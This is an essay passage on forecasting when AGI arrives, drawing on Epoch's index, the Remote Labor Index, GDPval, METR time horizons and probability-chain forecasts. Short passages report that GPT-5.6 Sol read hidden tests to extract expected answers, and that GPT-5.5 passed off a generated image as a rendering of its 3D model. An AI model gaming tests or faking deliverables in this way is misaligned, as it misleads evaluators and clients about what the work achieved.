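Because each test is informative for only a short time, a long record of progress has to combine many of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and Epoch uses it for its Capabilities Index. The method estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together, by finding the values that best fit all the known scores.

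Suppose an old model scores 50% on an old test and a newer model scores 88%. By the formula above, the newer model is 2 units better. On a harder test, the newer model scores only 12% and the latest model scores 50%, so the latest model is another 2 units better. Because the newer model took both tests, we can add the two gaps and place the latest model 4 units ahead of the old one, even though those two never took the same test.

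Epoch rates models on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). The scale is based on tests of programming, mathematics, knowledge, writing and work as an agent. GPT-4 scores about 126 and Astra 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch put the recent pace at about 15 points a year, and a later update lowered that to 14.

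A steady rise on this index is better evidence of steady progress than a rise on any one test. The S-shape distorts it less, because new tests take over as old ones saturate. Ho and colleagues also don't assume anything about how quickly abilities grow, so their method doesn't force the line to be straight.

The points have no natural meaning. A rate of 15 points a year means that the best models improve each year by three-quarters of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If Epoch had given those two models scores of 0 and 1, the rate would be 0.75 a year and Astra's score would be 1.85 instead of 167. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a similar scale to study AI prices and states that the scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary. The scores can still be used to compare models, but a score of 167 isn't a share of any total.

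It also means the rate isn't enough to predict when AGI will arrive, because nobody knows what AGI would score. At 15 points a year, progress from Astra's level would take less than a year to reach 180, five and a half years to reach 250, and about fifteen and a half years to reach 400.

Giving the same tests to people wouldn't settle where AGI belongs on a scale based on those tests. Most people would score close to zero on FrontierMath, so they would probably rank below models that can't learn an ordinary job. A panel of top experts would rank much higher, but their scores would measure only how good they are at those tests. If AGI requires abilities that the tests leave out, a model could outscore the experts and still not be AGI.

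Even the ranking of today's models depends on the choice of tests. Astra has the highest score on Epoch's index. But on an index from Artificial Analysis, another organisation that compares models, OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 61.2, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Four days later, Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index, and the two models tied at 53 without either needing to change. The averages of human-like abilities discussed earlier also depend on which tests are included.

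### Two tests of paid work

Some researchers test AI on paid work rather than exam questions. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, describes a test that uses projects freelancers had already completed, mostly for clients. The researchers bought work samples from freelancers on the website Upwork and ended up with 240 projects. The AI gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

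OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers office work more broadly. Its tasks come from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and property managers, in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their own work. Other professionals then compared the AI's work with a human expert's without being told which was which.

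| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 240 freelance projects | 1,320 office tasks, of which 220 are public |
| Typical results | 3D models, videos, designs, music | Reports, spreadsheets, slides |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours |
| Best score at launch in 2025 | 2.5% | 47.6% |
| Best score in February 2026 | 4% | 74% |
| Later score in 2026 | 15.8% (Claude Fable 5) | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) |

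GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval but only 6.25% on the Remote Labor Index, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. Someone could cite the first score to argue that AI can do most computer work, or the second to argue that it can do hardly any.

The best score rose by about 37 points on GDPval and 13 on the Remote Labor Index, but the S-shaped curve makes the second gain look smaller than it is. In the formula's units of ability, the gains are 1.8 and 2.0. AI may have been improving about equally fast at both kinds of work, though it started from very different levels.

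The early scores on the Remote Labor Index were also too low to rank models reliably. Manus, the best agent at launch, scored 2.5%, which is six projects out of 240. Two other agents completed five and GPT-5 completed four, so one or two lucky projects could have changed the order. The six projects were fairly cheap, earning Manus $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%.

Better software accounts for part of the later rise. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had only an hour per project, on computers without much of the relevant software. For the latest results, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours, installed over 30 professional programs and added a second AI agent to criticise the first one's work, as it describes in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

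Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% under the new conditions and Fable 5 scored 15.8%, so the model matters too. But the comparison isn't quite equal, because Fable 5 costs more to run and had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50.

A high GDPval score is also easy to misread. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 74% in early 2026 by winning 60% of its comparisons with experts and tying 14%. Two equally good professionals with the same share of ties would each have scored 57%, so by this measure AI had already overtaken the experts.

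That result may not be entirely reliable. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time. They could sometimes guess which work came from an AI, because OpenAI's models used so many dashes and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. About 5% of the tasks also require a forecast or analysis as of a date that has now passed, so a model with web access can look up what happened. One of these tasks is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025.

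None of this is likely to explain a score of 84.9%. The bigger problem is that GDPval gives the AI all the information it needs in one set of instructions, while real employees spend a lot of time working out what their boss wants and where to find things. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some of the context, the models did worse.

### Why scores on work can lag behind exams

A client judges a project as a whole, while an exam usually gives credit for each correct answer. As in Karpathy's march of nines, small failure rates add up over a long job. An AI that meets each of a project's 20 requirements 90% of the time would score 90% on an exam that marked them separately, but would complete only 12% of such projects. If it met each requirement 98% of the time, it would complete 67%. Scores on whole projects can therefore stay low while exam scores approach 100%, and then rise very quickly.

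This fits many of the early failures on the Remote Labor Index. Mazeika and colleagues found that 36% of the AI's submissions were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. In one typical case, a video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. An agent that does most of a project well still gets nothing if the client can't open the file.

Many projects also require the AI to look at its work and notice what is wrong. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to make a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and a realistic picture of that model. The 3D model was crude, so GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't based on the 3D model.

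An automated judge could easily miss this kind of cheating. The Center for AI Safety built one that opened the files and tried to inspect them as a client would. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times the score human evaluators gave. A developer who used a judge like this for reinforcement learning might train a model to produce work that only looks right.

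A project's length doesn't explain whether AI fails at it. On the Remote Labor Index, models did about as well on projects that took people a long time as on short ones. This doesn't fit well with the assumption behind METR's time horizon that longer tasks are harder. AI can produce digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but it struggles to transcribe a piece of music or test a fast-moving video game.

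Work scores don't always lag behind exam scores. AI was already close to the experts on GDPval when it was first tested, perhaps because writing reports and filling in spreadsheets are much closer to what language models are trained on. People who expect AGI soon can reasonably say that scores on the Remote Labor Index follow an S-curve and have only just reached the steep part. But that forecast is about 3D models, videos and other freelance projects, and the index leaves out a lot of ordinary work too.

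### Learning from weeks of experience

The Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork and projects that require talking to the client, such as tutoring. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication between people or on knowledge that experienced workers have but rarely write down. A third test, APEX-Agents, is a little closer to office life because it gives the AI a computer full of irrelevant files, duplicates and half-finished projects. But in all three, the AI gets one set of instructions and hands in one set of results. Brand and Burnham conclude that if AI got perfect scores, workers would delegate more tasks and spend more time planning and checking, but the scores still wouldn't show that AI could do whole jobs.

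For people like Ng, the most important ability these tests leave out is learning on the job. ARC-AGI-3 tests learning, but only over a short period, since people can finish one of its games in about 20 minutes. OpenAI's launch table includes a memory test on which Astra scored 96.3%, up from 73.8% for Sol. That test measures how well a model finds specific passages in a very long text, which is different from learning on the job. A new employee who could look up every email the company had ever sent would still have to learn which customers need careful handling.

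Researchers could measure learning over weeks by giving an AI a job for thirty working days, with feedback from a manager, and then testing it and a fresh copy of the same model on the same new tasks. The difference between their scores would show how much the first copy had learned. Repeating this with each year's best model would show whether AI was getting better at learning from experience, which a higher score on an ordinary benchmark can't show.

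Such a test would be expensive and take six weeks. Companies now release new models so often that by the time the results came out, most customers might have stopped using the model tested. The researchers would also have to decide whether the experienced copy could pass its notes to the fresh one. If the fresh copy did just as well with the notes, the AI would have learned only what it could write down. That might be enough for many office jobs, but probably not for Ng's truck driver in the jungle.

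## From a yearly rate of progress to a date

A test lasting thirty working days would still be much shorter than Ng's five-year thesis. To calculate when AI will manage a task as long as the thesis, forecasters need a scale that covers both the thesis and what AI can do today. The most widely used candidate is METR's time horizon, which describes an AI's ability in hours of human work. Forecasters can put a working week, a working year or a PhD on the same scale.

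### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the average time taken by the people who succeed. METR then runs an AI on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the task's length.

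The curve is the S-shape from educational testing again, with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × log2(H / t)))

Here t is the task's length, k is the steepness of the curve, and H is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. The 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which that chance is 80%.

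METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Mythos preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at 3.1 hours. If we take the 16 hours as exact, k is about 0.59. On that curve, Mythos has a 91% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 32% chance of completing a task that takes a person a 40-hour week.

The hours in a 16-hour horizon measure how long a person would need for a task, not how long an AI can work unsupervised. AI agents usually finish several times faster when they succeed. An AI's chance of success also varies between tasks near its horizon, so it isn't even on every one. On tasks of roughly two hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

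METR times people who are new to each task. An employee who already knew the project would often finish much sooner, so a 16-hour horizon covers less than two days of that employee's normal work.

### Which doubling time to use

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with more long tasks. The estimated doubling time depends heavily on the year the fit starts.

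| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Later readings in 2026 | About 4 months | 8 times |

The longest fit uses the most data, but it averages over years before developers trained models to reason. The shortest fit describes the recent past better, but it uses few models, so one unusual model can change it a lot. METR also calculated the 89-day figure before it corrected a mistake in its curve fitting that March. 80,000 Hours now gives four months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a figure of 3.6 months from The Information's coverage of METR's November update.

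Figures in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) show how much one model's result can change the estimated rate of progress. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, o1 reached 40 minutes in December 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The horizon therefore doubled every 6.3 months between the first two models and every 3.4 months between the last two. But David Rein of METR has called the measurement "extremely noisy." METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours, so the recent doubling time could be anywhere from 2.1 to 4.8 months.

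The speed-up looks real even at the slow end of that range, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) gives another reason to believe in it. Fithian dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Models covered most of the easier stretch between GPT-4 and o1, when the horizon was doubling more slowly, and then sped up on the harder one.

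Forecasters who relied on the long-run trend underestimated AI progress in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecast for the end of the year with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The forecaster decided this was too low a few weeks later, when Opus 4.6 came out. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, can do tasks that take people about a working week.

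### Extrapolating to a working year and a thesis

Suppose we start from Mythos's 16 hours in spring 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 7 doublings away:

log2(2,000 / 16) ≈ 7

Ng's five-year thesis takes about 10,000 hours, which is 9.3 doublings away. Multiplying 9.3 by the doubling time gives the time needed to get there.

| Doubling time | A working year | A five-year thesis |
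|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years (early 2028) | 2.3 years (summer 2028) |
| 4 months | 2.3 years (summer 2028) | 3.1 years (mid-2029) |
| 196 days | 3.8 years (early 2030) | 5.0 years (spring 2031) |

Starting from Astra gives similar dates. If its horizon was 40 hours in September 2026 and AI horizons double every 3.6 months, they will reach a working year in spring 2028 and the thesis in early 2029.

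None of these dates is decades away, and choosing a longer task adds little time. A 40-year career is about 80,000 hours, which is three doublings beyond the thesis, or one more year at four months per doubling. For the thesis to be 50 years away, each doubling would have to take more than five years. Someone who agrees with Ng therefore has to believe either that the horizon is the wrong measure or that its growth will slow enormously.

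### How wrong the starting point could be

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks in its earlier suite take that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. People had completed only five of the suite's 31 long tasks under timed conditions, so METR had to estimate how long the rest take.

Cheating can distort the result even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model found ways to read hidden tests and extract expected answers. Its horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated those attempts, and METR didn't consider either figure reliable. The figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 18 months of progress at four months per doubling.

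An error of 18 months is large for a measurement, but it can't move a date from 2028 to 2060. Requiring more reliability can't cause a delay that long either, if all the horizons keep growing at the same rate. Mythos's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours is 9.3 doublings short of a working year, and AI would succeed at year-long tasks 80% of the time at about the same point as it succeeded at five-year tasks half the time.

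METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. If we extend Mythos's curve anyway, the 99% horizon is about four minutes. Growing from there to a working year would take almost 15 doublings, or just under five years at four months per doubling.

To compensate for an agent's 50% reliability, a company might run it five times on the same task. At least one attempt would succeed 97% of the time if the attempts were independent, but GPT-5's results suggest that they often aren't, since it failed every time on a third of the tasks near its horizon. The company would also need to recognise the successful attempt, which is often easy for a program but takes an expert reader for a thesis.

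### Whether real work follows the same trend

The bigger risk is that progress on METR's tasks is a poor guide to progress on other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) measured time horizons for activities such as self-driving and using a computer. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

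A low starting level alone doesn't delay AGI very long. If the horizon for some kind of work is a thousand times shorter, it is ten doublings behind, which is 3.3 years at four months per doubling. Slower growth in that horizon would delay AGI much more.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* uses data on the company's own research to estimate how often its agents complete real tasks by themselves. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

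We can put METR's kind of curve through the two success rates for each month, using 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time | Time to a working year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | 4 years |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 20 years |

The same data therefore puts year-long work four years away if we require 50% reliability, or twenty years away if we require 80%. The agents became much better at long tasks but still failed many short ones, so the curve rose and became flatter.

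These estimates are very rough because each curve has only two points. If the agents' success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in October was really 48% instead of 46%, the 20 years would fall to about seven. But in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses more detailed data and also gets an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's tasks are 33 times as high for OpenAI and 41 times as high for Google. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than those estimates predict.

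Naam is right that benchmark horizons exaggerate what agents can do unsupervised at work, but his choice of an 80% success rate makes progress look slower than 50% would. The right threshold depends on how long the agent's work takes to check. An agent that succeeds half the time is very useful if a researcher can tell in five minutes whether it has succeeded, but even 80% may be too low if checking takes as long as doing the task.

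METR has also started testing judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, in November 2026. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A researcher might design a useful test in a few days, which is within Astra's horizon on software, so the task's length doesn't explain its difficulty.

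### Whether a thesis is just a very long task

METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The parts of a long task have to depend on one another, as they do when an engineer debugs a complicated system and each fix reveals a new problem, or when a student writes a thesis.

But a thesis also requires more learning than METR's tasks do. Someone doing a two-hour task learns little along the way, while a PhD student spends much of the five years learning enough to write the thesis. An AI that has already read the whole literature might skip years of that work, so 10,000 hours could overstate the difficulty. But an AI that can't learn from its own failed experiments might never finish, however long its horizon on software tasks. We can't tell from the number of hours which of these is closer to the truth.

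Researchers will struggle to find out by extending METR's method. With twenty year-long tasks and three people on each, they would have to pay for 60 working years before testing any AI. By the time they finished, the models they wanted to test would be out of date.

### Limits on computing power

The extrapolation also assumes that the doubling time won't change. METR found that an exponential curve fits the horizon from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line. But the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, so the good fit doesn't rule out a slowdown.

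One reason to expect a slowdown is that the trend depends on inputs that can't keep growing this fast. According to 80,000 Hours, the computing power used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit of it about three times as effective every year. Together, these amount to a twelvefold yearly increase in what 80,000 Hours calls effective compute.

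Dario Amodei expects the biggest training runs in about 2028 to cost around $10 billion, which large technology companies can afford. If the computing power used in the biggest runs kept growing fourfold a year for another five years, it would increase about 1,000 times. At constant prices, a single run would then cost about $10 trillion. Chips would have to become 100 times cheaper in those five years to bring that down to $100 billion.

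Some of the recent speed of progress may also have been a one-off. In 2024, developers spent very little of their training compute on reinforcement learning, so they could increase that part much faster than the total. Reinforcement learning now takes up most of the total, so it can't keep growing faster than the total for long.

80,000 Hours expects these limits on computing power to start slowing progress around 2030. At four months per doubling, AI would reach both the working year and the thesis before then. At 196 days per doubling, it would reach the working year just as the limits arrived, with 2.3 doublings left before the thesis. If progress then became three times slower, AI would reach the thesis in late 2033 instead of spring 2031. The limits therefore add the most time to forecasts that were already long.

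### AI that speeds up AI research

Progress could instead accelerate if AI does more of the research that improves AI. A better model would speed up work on its successor, and that successor would speed up work on the next model even more. People in the field call this recursive self-improvement.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. This share doesn't directly show how much faster research became. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, a project would take 74% as long, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The actual speed-up could be higher because AI also helps with work that people lead, but the slowest part of a project always limits the gain.

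Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is the point at which AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In its August risk report, it said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. It then let METR study its internal data for 11 weeks. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess was that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI.

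METR's finding doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's earlier statement, because METR looked at later data and included three internal models better than any public one. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks Anthropic has now crossed its threshold. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

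Outsiders can't properly check how much of the speed-up AI caused. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about this, including much of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR concluded that extra computing power didn't explain the speed-up. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, the speed-up will be harder to sustain, because spending will reach its limits sooner than AI's contribution would.

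AI did much worse in an experiment on one well-defined research problem. Since 2024, volunteers have competed to train a small language model as fast as possible, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that another 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human work. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already fast version, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The best two achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, and the AIs were cheaper than people only on small budgets, $3,300 at most. These models are older than Astra, and the volunteers had already found the easier improvements. Still, the experiment shows that an AI can be good value for small improvements without being able to take over a research programme.

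A moderate feedback loop would bring the earlier dates forward by less than one might expect. Suppose the first doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the same time, or 10% more.

| Each doubling takes | A working year | A five-year thesis |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |
| The same time | 2.3 years | 3.1 years |
| 10% more time | 3.2 years | 4.7 years |

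In the first case, the formula gives an infinite horizon after 40 months. No real quantity can become infinite, so the formula must fail before then. It can describe a few years of acceleration but not how it ends.

### Toby Ord's broad timelines

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, thinks forecasters put far too much trust in trends like these. In an interview recorded in July 2026, he gave 2038 as his median date for transformative AI, which he defines as AI that is capable of taking over the world and that at least doubles the speed of scientific progress. His 80% range runs from about three years away to more than a hundred.

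He argues, among other things, that nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to AGI. This is true, but it doesn't justify such a wide range on its own. Even if AGI required a horizon of a million hours, or 500 working years, it would be 16 doublings from Mythos's level, which would take a little over five years at four months per doubling.

His argument about hidden layers of ability is stronger. Mathematicians once spent about half their time on calculations, which calculators later took over. Software then took over much of their algebra. Each time, other parts of the job turned out to matter more, such as choosing interesting questions and inventing new fields. If AI now takes over proving theorems, there may be one more layer left or ten, and we can't tell how many from a trend in the layer we can measure.

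Ord also points out that progress has been fastest where a computer can check the answer. A model trained the same way to run a profitable café might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. 80,000 Hours is more optimistic, partly because judging a business strategy is easier than inventing one, so AI could grade other AIs' attempts. It also notes that o1 improved at legal reasoning without any obvious training in it. METR's results on judgment fit Ord's view better, but they come from one round of tests, so they can't show how fast models are improving.

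Finally, Ord thinks some abilities take calendar time to acquire. A brilliant graduate isn't ready to run Apple, and a brilliant AI might not be either, because some of the knowledge comes from living through recessions and conflicts within the company. He estimates that this could add six months to 20 years, depending on the job. Many copies of an AI could pool their experience, but they would still have to wait for events like recessions to happen.

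Even so, Ord isn't confident that AGI is far away. He says he can't rule out transformative AI within nine months. His range is wide because he thinks several very different accounts of what is missing could be true.

### When the trend depends on unknown discoveries

Ng expects a long wait mainly because he thinks AGI needs breakthroughs, but METR's trend could continue even if he is right about that. Since 2019, researchers have discovered how to train models on human feedback and how to train them to reason, and the trend already includes the resulting gains. Extrapolating it assumes that similar discoveries will keep coming. The need for breakthroughs undermines the forecast only if they take much longer to make than the earlier ones did, or if AGI needs an ability that the trend doesn't measure.

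In the second case, we have to estimate how many discoveries are missing and how long each takes. Suppose researchers must make them one after another, and each is equally likely to come at any time. The table shows the median wait and, in brackets, the range that contains the middle 80% of outcomes.

| Discoveries missing | One every 2 years on average | One every 10 years on average |
|---|---|---|
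| 1 | 1.4 years (0.2 to 4.6) | 7 years (1 to 23) |
| 3 | 5.3 years (2.2 to 11) | 27 years (11 to 53) |
| 6 | 11 years (6 to 19) | 57 years (32 to 93) |

80,000 Hours writes that new drivers of progress have come along every couple of years, which matches the first column of waits. Khoja and Hiscott's view that long-term memory needs one breakthrough like the reasoning models belongs in the top row of that column. Ng's "many decades" requires several missing discoveries and long waits between them. He may be right about both, but recent history better supports the shorter waits. However, the recent discoveries may have been the easy ones, and researchers can't tell how many are left.

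Steady growth and waiting for discoveries also differ in how much closer each year brings AGI. If AGI only requires a longer time horizon, each doubling brings it measurably closer. If it requires three unknown discoveries, AI could improve on every benchmark for ten years while none of the three arrived, and then reach AGI soon after the last one. Ten years of rising scores would therefore be compatible with either case. The wait for discoveries also depends on whether researchers search for several at once. If each of the three took ten years on average, the median wait would be 27 years searching for one at a time and 16 years searching for all three at once.

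### Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps

Another way to forecast without a trend is to list everything that has to happen and estimate the probability of each step. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses this method for AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and that companies have deployed widely. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Ted Sanders worked at OpenAI at the time.

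| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms for AGI | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots on a large scale | 60% |
| Chip and power production grow enough | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% |
| War doesn't stop it | 70% |
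| Pandemics don't stop it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't stop it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. One objection is that multiplying many numbers below one always gives a small result. Ten steps with an 80% chance each would give only 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that such a method is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they think their steps are all necessary and say they estimated each probability assuming the previous steps had succeeded.

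That adjustment is very hard to make well. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AGI is easy, in which case each of ten steps has a 95% chance, and a 50% chance that it is hard, in which case each has a 40% chance. Someone who considers each step separately gives it the average, 67.5%, and the product of ten is 2%. But the true chance is about 30%, because all ten steps usually succeed if AGI is easy:

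0.5 × 0.95^10 + 0.5 × 0.4^10 ≈ 30%

After the first few steps succeed, a careful forecaster should realise that AGI is probably easy and raise the later probabilities to nearly 95%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised some of theirs, assuming, for instance, that companies would build chip factories much faster in a world on track for AGI. They lowered others because they thought AGI would make war and strict regulation more likely. Both kinds of adjustment are reasonable, but the resulting estimate depends on whether they were big enough.

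The 16% for running costs now looks too low. It relied on an estimate of the human brain's computing power. METR found in 2024 that AI agents cost only about 3% as much as a person on tasks both could do well. Today's AI isn't AGI, so AGI's running costs could be different. But even if we raise the figure to 80%, the product is only 2%.

Most of the remaining pessimism comes from how the endpoint is defined. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate the chance that AGI transforms the economy by 2043, which also depends on robots, chip production and the absence of war, while Ng and Hassabis are mainly talking about whether AGI exists. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the first step, inventing the algorithms for AGI by 2043, a 60% chance, and the first two steps together 24%, but they put the chance of the transformation at less than 1%.
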